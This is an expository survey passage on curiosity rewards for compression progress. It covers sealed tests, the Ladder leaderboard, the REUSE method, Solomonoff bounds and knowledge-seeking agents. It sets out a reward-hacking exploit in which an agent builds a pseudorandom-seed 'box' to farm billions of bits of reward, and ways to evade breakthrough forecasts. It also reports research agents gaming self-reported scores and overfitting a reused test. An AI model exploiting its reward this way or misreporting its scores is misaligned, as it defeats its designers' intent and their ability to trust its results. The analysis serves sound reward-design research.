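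The proof that the Ladder works is a compression argument. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the step is 0.1, the published score can improve only about ten times. A list of when the improvements came and what they were therefore describes the whole sequence of answers. For 1,000 submissions, this list takes about 183 bits, so an attacker can reach far fewer models than with exact scores. Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a test of 4,000 examples, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises this bound by about 11%, while the possible error with exact scores grows tenfold.

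They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, and the differences were not statistically significant. So the protection did little harm to the ranking, though this competition had shown little overfitting.

The Ladder's published score never gets worse, so an agent rewarded by it keeps its full reward even if its model deteriorates after setting a record. Competitions don't have this problem. The agent can't earn more by relearning what it lost, because only new records count, but its total reward no longer equals the improvement in the final model. The designer can correct this by deploying the record-holding version instead of the last one.

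The Ladder's protection also depends on having a single score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests that measure several skills and let users weight them differently. Many more submissions can then be the best by some weighting, and each new record reveals some information about the test. For a fixed number of skills, the necessary test size still grows only with log k. But once the number of skills is of the order of log k, the necessary test size grows with √k, the same as if the test reported every score.

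Researchers attacked four collections of language model tests by combining existing models at random. On one of them, HELM Lite, an attacker who saw only total scores that set a new record falsely came first in 0.8% of trials. An attacker who saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks falsely came first in 99.2%. Reporting progress separately for each skill would help an agent decide what to practice, but it therefore requires a much larger test.

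### Counting what accept-or-reject decisions reveal

Several researchers have since used sealed tests for agents that rewrite their own programs, to choose which changes to keep rather than to supply a reward. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models improve both game-playing programs and the tests for them. In *Pong*, GPT-5.5's program passed all of its own tests but scored −21, the lowest possible score.

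Guo and colleagues added a hidden test that compares each new program with the current one and returns only "accept" or "reject". On *Breakout*, all six language models they tried produced better final programs with this test than with no protection. When the test revealed its scores, five of the models did worse and the sixth did equally well. This only suggests that hiding the scores helps, because there were three runs per model and results varied widely between runs.

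The acceptance rule accepts a new program unless it is clearly worse, so the score can decline gradually. If the rule allowed a 5% drop each time, ten accepted drops in a row could lower the score by 40%. Signed progress would subtract each drop.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reply more directly to Mittal and Gupta and others, objecting that work on sealed tests usually either treats new candidates as independent of the test data or limits feedback without counting the information that the decisions themselves reveal. The objection applies to the threshold of 1.64, which counts only the models the attacker submitted, but not to the finite-test theorem, which covers every model the agent could reach.

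Their method, REUSE, does this counting. In each round the agent proposes K changes, and it learns only which one, if any, the system adopted. If the system has adopted p changes before round t, the number of possible histories is

(number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1) × K^p

With eight proposals per round, three adoptions before round 100 could have happened in 156,849 × 512, or about 80 million, ways. REUSE divides a total error allowance, such as 5%, among all the comparisons that could arise, so a change needs stronger evidence as the run gets longer. Suppose the old and new versions get different results on 10% of the tasks in a 2,000-task test. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is then about 2.7 percentage points in the first round and 6.0 points in round 100 after three adoptions.

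Sun and colleagues tested this on an agent that adjusted a program for classifying forest cover. In 30 runs of 200 rounds each, with 2,000 test examples, a system that always adopted the best-scoring change made 75 false adoptions, almost a fifth of its adoptions, while REUSE made none. Their true improvements were nearly the same, at 7.04 points for the simple system and 7.02 for REUSE. The false adoptions did little harm in this search, but they would matter if each one earned a reward.

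### Overfitting without an attacker

An agent could carry out these attacks, but ordinary research agents often don't. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents eight machine learning problems. When the agents saw exact scores from a reused test, their results on fresh data stayed close to their test results. When the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the best so far, they did as well or slightly better on all eight problems. A designer can therefore withhold the exact score with little loss of performance, at least for an agent that can reason about what to try next. A simple scheduler that needs a number after every step may lose more performance.

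The same agents overfitted heavily when Bertran and colleagues gave them the test data and told them to maximize the test score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. The researchers detected this by compressing the agent's strategy into a prompt of 128 tokens (short pieces of text), which has room for a real strategy but not for a memorized test. They then asked a new agent to rebuild the model from the prompt without the test. The rebuilt model fell short of the original at all 38 of those checkpoints and at six of the other 64.

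*AIRA_2* (2026) reports that research agents in a collection of machine learning competitions picked their final entries by scores on data they had already used to guide their search. Picking by the true test scores would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Reusing the data explains only part of this gap, because some agents also gamed their self-reported scores.

### Choosing and replacing the test data

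The theorems guarantee progress only on the chosen test. Mittal and Gupta state that their result doesn't certify that the agent is safe. The result also assumes that the test stays sealed, so it doesn't protect against an agent that can edit the test or the score.

Using a fixed test also removes part of curiosity's appeal. Schmidhuber's agent can earn reward for any pattern it finds, including patterns its designer never thought of. With a sealed test, the agent earns nothing for a discovery that doesn't help on the test, and it loses reward if the discovery displaces a tested skill. The designer therefore has to know in advance roughly what is worth learning.

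Replacing the test from time to time would allow for new subjects and limit the damage from leaked scores, but it would also let the agent collect more unearned reward. Suppose the designer switches from test A to test B halfway through. The total reward is then the improvement on A before the switch plus the improvement on B after it. Each test can add up to 2Δ of unearned reward, so the maximum doubles to 4Δ. After the switch, the agent can also forget what only A measured without losing reward. If the designer later returns to A, the agent can earn reward for relearning it. The designer can prevent this by keeping the old test items in the score and only adding new ones, as long as every comparison follows the same-data rule.

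## Ciphers and pseudorandom strings as an endless source of reward

A sealed test gives the agent no reward for a pattern that its designer didn't plan for. Schmidhuber's rule has the opposite weakness, because it scores the agent on its whole history and rewards any new pattern there, including one that the agent planted. The agent can easily plant one with a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a short secret seed into a long string that looks random to anyone without the seed. The agent fills its history with such a string, then learns the seed and earns a reward for almost all of its bits.

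### One gigabyte from a 128-bit seed

Suppose the agent has built a box with a generator inside. The box picks a 128-bit seed at random, keeps it hidden, and shows the agent a gigabyte of output, or 8 billion bits. The compressor can do no better than treat each bit as a coin toss, so the string adds 8 billion bits to the code length. The box then displays the seed, and the compressor can replace the string with an instruction to run the generator on that seed. If the generator takes 10,000 bits to write down and the history starts out empty, two rounds look like this:

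| Event | Code length in bits | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|
| The first string arrives | rises from 0 to 8,000,000,000 | 0 |
| The box shows the first seed | rises to 8,000,000,128 | 0 |
| The compressor learns to use the seed | falls to 10,128 | +7,999,990,000 |
| The second string and its seed arrive | rises to 8,000,010,256 | 0 |
| The compressor learns to use the second seed | falls to 10,256 | +8,000,000,000 |

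Learning the lamp's colors earned 200 bits, so one seed earns as much reward as 40 million lamps. From the second round on, the agent already has the generator and learns only a random 128-bit seed. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible seeds, so the agent would run out of time or storage long before it had used them all.

The seed has to stay out of the history until the string has arrived. If the agent picked the seed, the history would already contain it, because the history records the agent's actions. The compressor could then use the seed from the start and encode the string in hardly any bits.

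*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the compressor can't find the pattern sooner. By the standard definition, no efficient algorithm can tell a generator's output from true randomness noticeably better than chance. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Nor can an efficient algorithm guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Finzi and colleagues prove that such an algorithm needs almost n bits to encode n bits of output, although the true entropy is only the length of the seed. The agent's reward comes from the gap between these two numbers, here 8 billion bits and 128 bits.

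Such generators exist only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is conjectured but unproven. The agent could use a weaker generator, though, because its string only has to be too hard for its own compressor to compress. Finzi and colleagues note that cryptographers have also worked on weaker schemes, such as ones meant to resist only attackers limited to quadratic time.

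Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* uses π as an example of data that looks random but has a short description. A short program computes all its digits, but a simple statistical learner that sees only the recent digits can't predict the next one better than chance. Finding the pattern takes a compressor that can search for programs, and the same is true of the box. A small neural network probably couldn't use the seed even after seeing it. But an agent can earn the reward for π only once, because π is a single string, while the box produces a new string for every new seed.

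### Revealing the key or searching for it

Two people raised this objection separately in 2009. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits one version to a personal communication from Steve Rayhawk. In Rayhawk's version, a generator expands an n-bit seed, "unknown but accessible," into a string of 2^n bits. The agent stores the string, looks up the seed and re-encodes the string in about n bits. It can make its compression progress as large as it likes by increasing n. Looks adds that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain human curiosity, art and science.

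The other version comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put it to Schmidhuber after his talk on compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The journal The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live, and Yudkowsky recounts the exchange in *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He told Schmidhuber that the way to maximize compression progress was to build something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. He was concerned with what a powerful AI would do if compression progress were its goal. He uses the exchange to show that designers tend to think of attractive ways to score well, such as science and art, and overlook the strange option that scores highest.

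The two versions work in almost the same way. A typical stream cipher flips a bit of the message wherever a pseudorandom stream has a 1, so if the message is all zeros, the encrypted text is the pseudorandom stream. Finzi and colleagues point out that the random number generator in JAX, a software library for machine learning, works by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. But Yudkowsky's version needs a message with a pattern, because if the box encrypted truly random bits, the key would only turn one incompressible string into another, and the agent would save no bits.

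In a third version, from an online discussion, nobody reveals the key. The sender picks the first k bits of the key at random and sets the rest to zero, so the agent has to try the possibilities. An agent that tests a billion keys per second needs at most 18 minutes to find 40 unknown bits, but about 10^22 years to try every combination of 128. The sender can therefore make the search as hard as it likes by choosing k, and can start again with a new key once the agent finds the old one.

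Schmidhuber's formula gives the same reward whether the agent searches for a key or reads it off a display, even though searching looks more like discovery. The reward depends only on the code lengths before and after learning. Searching slows the agent down, so an agent that can choose would rather have the key revealed and start on the next string at once.

### The same-data rule and signed scoring

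The box satisfies the same-data rule. In the first round, the old and new compressors both encode a history that contains the string and the seed. The old one needs 8,000,000,128 bits and the new one 10,128, so the improvement is real. The 10,128 bits already include the generator and the seed, so counting the model's size makes no difference.

Signed scoring doesn't help because the compressor never gets worse. The code length jumps by 8 billion bits whenever a new string arrives, but the formula ignores the jump because it compares two compressors on the same history. In the forget-and-relearn cycle, the designer could withhold the reward by keeping a copy of the best earlier compressor. That doesn't work here because no earlier compressor contained the new seed. If the designer subtracted the bits each string adds when it arrives, the agent would lose 128 bits per round, but it would again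 prefer sitting in the dark.

The repeated reward depends on what counts as the compressor. In Schmidhuber's formula, C(p, h) is the length of a program that reproduces a particular history. The old program must contain the second string in full, and the agent earns the reward when the compressor replaces that string with the seed.

A designer could instead treat the compressor as a general procedure that searches for a short encoding of any history. After the first round, this procedure could encode each string using the generator and the seed displayed after it. The same-data rule tests the old procedure on a history that already includes the second seed, so the old procedure would encode the second string in about 128 bits and leave no progress to reward. The agent might get around this by changing the generator or how the box displays the seed, so that the old procedure no longer detects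 the pattern.

This protection also requires a procedure that can read ahead. Many compressors predict the history in order, so they reach the string before the seed. Such a compressor can encode the second string briefly only after it has stored the seed in memory. The old version hasn't stored it, so the agent earns the full reward again.

A sealed test blocks the trick as long as the test doesn't contain the box's strings, because knowing a seed doesn't help the model predict anything else. Mittal and Gupta's theorem about noise is less useful here. It limits the total reward from a random part of the test to the starting loss minus the entropy. That limit is low only for data that really are random, and the box's strings only look random to the agent. A gigabyte generated from a 128-bit seed has at most 128 bits of entropy, so the limit would be almost 8 billion bits.

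### Charging for running time

Looks argues that the size of the reward depends on how the designer weighs running time against program length, and on which programs the agent can find.

If running time isn't counted, the compressor can describe the string in a few bits without knowing the seed. It stores roughly the first n bits of the string and a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits, then uses that seed to generate the rest. Storing a few more bits makes a false match very unlikely. This description is about as long as one that contains the seed, so learning the seed doesn't improve compression.

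The other case is the variant of Schmidhuber's formula that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. In Looks' example the string has 2^n bits, so even a program that contains the seed needs about 2^n steps to write it out. A program without the seed has to test 2^n seeds against n stored bits, which takes about n × 2^n steps. Leaving out the fixed lengths of the generator and the search program, the scores are

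without the seed: n + log(n × 2^n) = 2n + log n

with the seed: n + log(2^n) = 2n

and the reward for learning the seed is log n, or 7 bits when n is 128. Looks gives the two scores as about n + log n and about n. He seems to have left out either the program's length or the time needed to write out the string, but the missing n is the same in both scores, so his difference is correct.

His result holds only for extremely long strings, however. No agent could observe 2^128 bits. More generally, an agent that has time to read 2^n bits needs only about n times as long to try every seed, so the seed isn't well hidden from it. The gigabyte is a more realistic case. Writing it out takes about 2^33 steps, while the search still takes 2^135:

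without the seed: 128 + 135 = 263

with the seed: 128 + 33 = 161

The reward is now 102 bits. For a string of N bits that is much shorter than 2^n, it is about

n + log n − log N

so the reward grows almost in step with the length of the seed, much faster than a logarithm. It is still tiny compared with 8 billion bits, which supports Looks' broader point. But the agent can earn it again with every new seed, and it doesn't need a gigabyte to do so. A string of just 1,000 bits would earn 125 bits, so under this scoring the agent would do best with many short strings.

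Both calculations assume that the search program counts as a compressor the agent already has. At a billion steps per second, that program would run for about 10^24 years. The agent couldn't even confirm that it reproduces the string, and Schmidhuber's scheme measures a compressor by running it on the history. A real agent would have to store the string bit by bit until it learned the seed, and most of the reward then returns:

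| What the designer assumes | Score without the seed | Score with the seed | Reward in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time is free and the search counts | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| Running time has a logarithmic charge and the search counts | 263 | 161 | 102 |
| Running time has a logarithmic charge but the search is too slow to run | 8,000,000,033 | 161 | about 8 billion |

Looks concedes this. He says compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every seed. He therefore suggests weighting the reward by how important the data are.

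Even an agent that can do the search may collect the full reward, because the formula penalizes the time the compressor takes to reproduce the history but not the time the learning algorithm spends improving the compressor. With 40 unknown bits, the agent can store the gigabyte as it is, let its learning algorithm search for 18 minutes, and then add the key to the compressor. The new compressor is both short and fast.

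A designer might try to avoid the problem by scoring the history by its shortest fast description, whether or not the agent has found it. One such measure is Levin complexity, the smallest value of a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber relate it closely to the speed prior, which assigns lower probability to data that take longer to compute. Under Levin complexity, the gigabyte would score about 161 bits plus the length of the generator from the moment it arrived, and revealing the seed would not change that score.

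The measure can't serve as a curiosity reward, though, because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so it doesn't change when the agent learns. Measures of this kind are also hard to compute. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, study the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a set time. They prove that secure pseudorandom generators exist if and only if every efficient algorithm gets this length wrong for more than a small share of strings. So if the agent's generator is secure, the designer can't reliably compute the length of the string's shortest description with any efficient program.

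### Schmidhuber's position

Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a reply. Looks thanks both him and Rayhawk for discussions, so Schmidhuber probably knew of the argument by 2010. Yudkowsky recounts the question he asked at the conference but does not mention an answer.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) don't discuss ciphers, but their definition of interestingness fits the box very well. They say that when an agent with a compressed history observes a new object, the object may be noise, have a pattern of its own, or make the earlier history easier to describe. They call the object interesting in context if it does the last of these. A 128-bit seed that reduces a gigabyte to about 10,000 bits is an extreme example.

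Their paper also studies how an agent can predict further progress. Under two of their three sets of assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. An agent that relied on this alone would lose interest in the string before the seed appeared. But they also expect a more experienced agent to learn which kinds of data tend to become compressible, and an agent with a box would soon learn that the box's strings always do. *Driven by Compression Progress* likewise says that an agent gets bored with data that seem likely to remain incompressible "given the experience so far," but this agent's experience would be that the strings become compressible.

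Schmidhuber could fairly object that Yudkowsky overstates the proposal by presenting it as a complete goal for an AI. The 2008 paper says that many systems have external problems to solve, and it treats curiosity as a help when external rewards are rare. But including external rewards does little to block the trick, because the simplest combination in the paper adds the two kinds of reward. If a robot earns 100 points for reaching the exit of a maze and one point for every bit saved, saving one gigabyte earns as many points as reaching the exit 80 million times.

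### Wireheading or a wrong theory of interest

People who have discussed the argument online disagree about what kind of failure it describes. Some compare the failure to wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They say Schmidhuber's theory shouldn't have to solve wireheading, because it is an unsolved problem for agents in general. Others reply that the cipher game isn't wireheading, because it meets the theory's own conditions for being interesting and people still wouldn't enjoy it.

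The second view is more convincing as a criticism of a theory about people. The box doesn't change how the reward is calculated, and the compressor does save the bits. Some people would enjoy breaking one cipher, and few would want to break it a thousand times with a new key each time, but Schmidhuber's theory implies that every round is about as rewarding as the first.

Looks suggests another way human enjoyment differs from the theory. Experiments indicate that people discount a reward r that is t steps away hyperbolically, to roughly r/(1 + t), rather than exponentially, to rγ^t. The hyperbolic curve is steep at first, so people often take a small reward now and spoil a larger one later. He proposes that the most satisfying works of art prevent this by revealing their patterns gradually. When the box reveals a key, by contrast, the agent can save all 8 billion bits at once.

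Protecting the sensors, the stored history and the reward program from tampering would not stop an artificial agent from filling its history with encrypted strings. To prevent this, the designer has to change which improvements earn a reward. One possible starting point is epiplexity, proposed by Finzi and colleagues, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It counts the length of the best model and leaves out the bits that the model can't predict. To an efficient observer without the seed, a secure generator's output has almost no epiplexity, even if it takes 8 billion bits to store.

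## How much reward there is to collect

The box with the hidden seeds keeps producing reward because the agent can't work out the seeds. An agent with unlimited computing power would earn almost no reward from it, and a theorem from the 1970s limits the total reward such an agent could earn from a deterministic source.

### A limit for an ideal reasoner

The theorem comes from Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal reasoner that considers every environment a computer could simulate. It gives each environment ν a prior weight w_ν, predicts with the weighted average of them all, and shifts weight toward the environments that predict well. This average, the mixture ξ, assigns the data x the probability

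ξ(x) = sum over all ν of w_ν × ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability of x in environment ν. If μ is the true environment, one term of the sum is w_μ × μ(x), so ξ(x) can't be smaller than that. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + ln(1/w_μ)

The left side is the number of nats the reasoner needs to encode the data, and −ln μ(x) is the number it would need if it knew the true environment from the start. The expected difference between the two measures the reasoner's cumulative prediction error, which therefore never exceeds ln(1/w_μ), however long the reasoner observes.

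Suppose a reasoner considers eight equally likely rules, each of which fixes every future flash of a lamp as red or green. The true rule has a weight of 1/8, so the total surprise is at most ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. If each surprising flash rules out half the remaining rules, the reasoner gets 1 bit of surprise from each of three flashes and then predicts every later flash correctly.

Solomonoff set the weights to 2^(−K(μ)), where the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) explains that with these weights, the total surprise on deterministic data is at most K(μ) bits, even if the data never end.

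An agent's total surprise, the sum of each observation's code length when it arrives, also limits its lifetime reward for compression progress. If the agent starts with an empty history and we ignore the size of the model, the reward equals the total surprise minus the final code length of the history, which can't be negative.

The same limit applies to deterministic data that the agent generates itself. Suppose a 20,000-bit program runs the box and chooses the seeds by a fixed rule. An ideal reasoner could earn at most about 20,000 bits from it, however long it ran, while the agent in the cipher example earned about 8 billion bits from every string. If the seeds are random instead, each one adds 128 bits of surprise, but no later compressor can shorten those bits because they are noise.

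Chernov and colleagues also limit the error still to come after the reasoner has seen some data x. It is at most about

K(μ given x) + K(length of x)

bits, where the first term is the length of the shortest program for μ that may consult x. They give the example of a source that shows the same random-looking picture forever. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of color each can take 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original limit allows millions of bits of surprise. After one viewing, almost none remain, because the picture itself contains nearly everything there was to learn.

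### Why information gain has a different limit

An agent can also count its reward as information gain, the drop in its uncertainty about which environment is real. The total it can expect to gain is limited by the entropy of its prior weights. This limit is again 3 bits for eight equally likely rules, but it is infinite for Solomonoff's weights. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves that the entropy is infinite for every universal prior. By definition, no other valid prior exceeds a universal prior by more than a constant factor. If the entropy were finite, one could build a valid prior that exceeded the universal one by ever larger factors on more complex strings, which contradicts the definition.

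A prior can have infinite entropy even if the surprise in every environment is finite. As a simplified example, suppose environments that take k bits to describe have a combined weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), so half the weight goes to 1-bit environments, a sixth to 2-bit ones and a twelfth to 3-bit ones. The weights add up to 1, so the agent is certain to be in an environment with a finite description. But the average description length is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. A designer who starts from a universal prior therefore can't put a finite bound on the expected information gain in advance.

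If the agent has a finite lifetime, the total reward is limited again. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines information-seeking agents with a finite lifetime and a finite set of possible observations. If there are 16 possible observations, the agent can expect to gain at most 4 bits per step, because that is the most information an observation can carry on average.

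### Knowledge-seeking agents

A knowledge-seeking agent is an idealized agent whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) introduced the idea as an alternative to AIXI, the standard theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI depends on a "teacher" to define its rewards, but a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need one because it tries to explore its world completely.

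*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey, lists two early versions. The Shannon agent receives −log ξ(e) for an observation e, and the Square agent receives −ξ(e), where ξ(e) is the probability that the agent's mixture of candidate environments gave to e. Both agents therefore prefer observations that their mixture considered unlikely. This rewards learning if every candidate environment is deterministic. Each candidate then predicts the next observation with certainty, so the mixture is unsure only when the candidates disagree, and the observation will rule some of them out.

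In a world with noise, the mixture can be unsure even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose an agent can watch a lamp that it knows to be random, with four equally likely colors, or open a door that it thinks leads to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to a wall with probability 0.1:

| Utility, averaged over the possible observations | Watching the lamp | Opening the door |
|---|---|---|
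| Shannon: −log₂ ξ(e) | 2 | 0.47 |
| Square: −ξ(e) | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| Information gain in bits | 0 | 0.47 |

The Shannon and Square agents watch the lamp, and their preference for it does not weaken over time. An agent rewarded for information gain opens the door instead.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, built the agent in the last row. Its name, KL-KSA, refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The expected information gain from an action equals

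sum over all ν of w_ν × (divergence of ν from ξ)

so it is zero whenever all the environments make the same prediction, even if that prediction is a coin toss. Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids traps that it could not get out of.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements these agents in a web browser demonstration, where they move around a small grid with one tile that produces random observations. The Shannon and Square agents got stuck on the noise and stopped exploring, while KL-KSA explored normally. In a related experiment on a 10 × 10 maze, KL-KSA still had a little to learn after 200 steps, long after it had visited every tile it could reach.

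Leike and Hutter found that the Shannon agent can choose the wrong action even without noise. Solomonoff's mixture assigns some probability to the data ending, so the probabilities of the possible observations can add up to less than 1. The agent's value function counts the missing probability as information. In their example, one action would reveal which of two environments is real and has a value of 0.432, while another would reveal nothing and has a value of 0.5, so the agent picks the second. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves this problem.

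No computer can run any of these agents exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can compute better and better approximations of a nearly optimal knowledge-seeking agent, but nobody can tell in general when an approximation is good enough.

### Agents with limited computing power

For a real agent, the shortest description of the data that it can run matters more than the shortest one that exists. The time-bounded complexity K^r(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x within r steps. It never increases as r grows, so an agent can make compression progress on old data just by computing for longer.

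An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update together, following one of 256 rules that set each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. Suppose an agent finds a row of a million cells produced by running Rule 30 for a million steps, starting with one black cell. Rule 30 is chaotic, and there seems to be no shortcut for predicting it. An agent that doesn't have time for the trillion cell updates has to store the row as a million bits. If it later gets enough time, it can replace the row with the rule, the starting cell and the number of steps, which might take 600 bits. It has then made 999,400 bits of progress without observing anything new, while an ideal reasoner would have had the short description from the beginning.

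Finzi and colleagues gave language models the starting state of a 64-cell row in a cellular automaton and trained them to predict its state after 48 updates. With Rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models soon predicted perfectly and had nothing left to learn. With Rule 30, they made no progress. With Rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, they kept improving slowly as long as they got more computing time. An ideal reasoner that knew the setup but not which of the 256 possible rules was in use would face at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits of surprise in each case. An agent that manufactures data for reward would do best with Rule 54, although that rule's program is no longer than the others'.

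Finzi and colleagues define the best model for a given time limit as the program P that minimizes

length of P + average number of bits to encode the data with P

The first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. One of their estimates of epiplexity takes the loss on each training example when it arrived, subtracts the final model's loss on it, and adds up the differences. This sum equals the lifetime reward for compression progress when the history starts empty and the reward ignores the model's size. When fresh examples keep coming from one source, the lifetime reward is therefore a rough measure of how much structure the network has learned, though this estimate is typically several times higher than their stricter one.

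Lifetime reward does not match epiplexity for the cipher box. The final compressor has stored the seeds of the particular strings it was given, so the reward is billions of bits, while the epiplexity is close to zero.

The amount left to learn also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, with the final position written either before or after the moves. When the position came first, the moves were harder to predict, but with enough computing time the models also learned more structure. An agent might therefore increase its future reward just by recording the same games in a different order.

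An agent that generates its own data may have less reward to collect, because it may already have the program that produced them. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the concept to simulated markets and notes that the learnable structure can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. An agent that ran Rule 54 itself would have the rule and the starting row in its history, and a compressor able to run programs could use them at once. But a neural network that can't execute the code, or a compressor without enough time, would still have to find the patterns by training. Finzi and colleagues mention AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess are short, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about how to play well.

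Computation can therefore keep providing reward, but not arbitrarily fast. If no item takes more bits to encode on arrival than its raw size, the lifetime reward can't exceed the number of bits the agent has received. This limit is finite for any finite life, but it grows with every observation, so the agent never has to stop collecting reward.

### Forecasting the next breakthrough

With so much data available, an agent has to decide where to look for more progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether its past progress on an object can guide that choice. They split every description of a string into a model and the remaining bits needed to identify the string among all those that fit the model. The total length drops when a larger model captures a real pattern, but stays the same when the model only memorizes, because each bit added to the model removes just one remaining bit.

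Suppose an agent has searched all models of up to t bits, the last drop came at m bits, and the shortest total description so far has k bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length. About 2^(k − m) strings share this record and have no further drop, because their remaining k − m bits are random and can take any value. Only about 2^(k − t) strings share the record and still have a drop to come. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, then

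chance of another drop ≈ 2^(−(t − m))

up to a factor that grows as some power of the string's length. With m = 480 and t = 500, the exponential part is about one in a million.

Expected future progress depends on which of three priors over strings the agent uses. The length prior favors short strings, and the algorithmic prior favors strings with short programs. The speed prior also penalizes running time. The exponential fall holds under both the length and algorithmic priors, but their estimates differ greatly. If k is 1,000 and t is 500, another drop is about 499 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. If a drop occurs, the expected final description has 750 bits under the algorithmic prior and 998 under the length prior. Expected future progress is therefore about 62,000 times as large under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, further progress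 is so unlikely that the agent should treat its current description as final.

The theory measures stagnation with the busy beaver function rather than in ordinary time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use this function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run, to convert model size into running time. It grows faster than any computable function, so no real agent could wait that long.

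They therefore also tested the idea on three simple computing systems, running every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps:

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Repeatedly deletes two symbols from the front of a word and adds others at the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | A cellular automaton, here with 512 cells | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | A programming language with single-character commands | about 2.3 billion |

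When several programs produced the same output at different speeds, the researchers could see when a shorter but slower description became available. In all three systems, the more steps had passed since the last progress, the less progress remained on average. The speed prior was less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, whose programs take time to produce anything complex. The experiments cover only the outputs of very short programs, so they don't show that neural networks learning from images or text follow the same curve.

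In the theory, how recently the last drop occurred matters much more than the size and number of earlier drops. The curricula of Baranes and Oudeyer, Kanitscheider and colleagues, and Gaven and colleagues instead favor tasks with the largest recent change.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber did not test the forecast on an agent that builds data to exploit it, but their results suggest that the forecast would screen out only crude attempts. An agent that followed the forecast would lose interest in a single encrypted gigabyte, but it could divide the gigabyte into a thousand blocks and have the box reveal a new key every minute. The last breakthrough would then never be more than a minute old, so the forecast would rank the box above most natural data, where discoveries come irregularly.

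The exponential fall depends on strings arriving at random from one of the priors. Strings with a long, steady series of drops are rare under those priors, but an agent that chooses which strings to build can build them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point to objects that seem to reveal new patterns at every level, such as the weather, living things, the Mandelbrot set (a fractal) and Conway's Game of Life (a cellular automaton). For these they expect a long record of progress to predict more progress. An agent can't use a forecast based only on that record to choose between studying biology and studying fractals.

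### A capped reward or an open supply

Mittal and Gupta's sealed test avoids all this by capping the total reward at the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. But the agent loses its reason to explore as it nears that limit.

Suppose the gap is 2 nats and each round of exploration closes half of what remains. The rounds earn 1, 0.5, 0.25 nats and so on. If each round takes effort equivalent to 0.01 nats of reward, the seventh is still worthwhile, earning about 0.016, but the eighth would earn only 0.008. The agent therefore stops after seven rounds, having collected almost all the reward. It then has no motive to investigate anything, even if there is still something worth finding.

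The designer can restart exploration by adding a new subject to the test. If it is unrelated to the old ones and equally hard, another 2 nats become available. With a new subject every month, the total available reward has no upper limit, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will ever run out. As long as the designer chooses the subjects independently of the agent, each reward still reflects real improvement on the current test, apart from sampling error. If the agent can add its own discoveries to the test, it can explore beyond what the designer thought of, but it can also submit the output of its box.

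BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and described by Leike and Hutter, lets curiosity fade instead. It explores for a set period when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes one step toward its external reward. The threshold slowly falls toward zero, so a small gap in knowledge that the agent once ignored can later set off another round of exploration. Under suitable conditions, the share of time it spends exploring shrinks to zero, and its average performance approaches the best possible.

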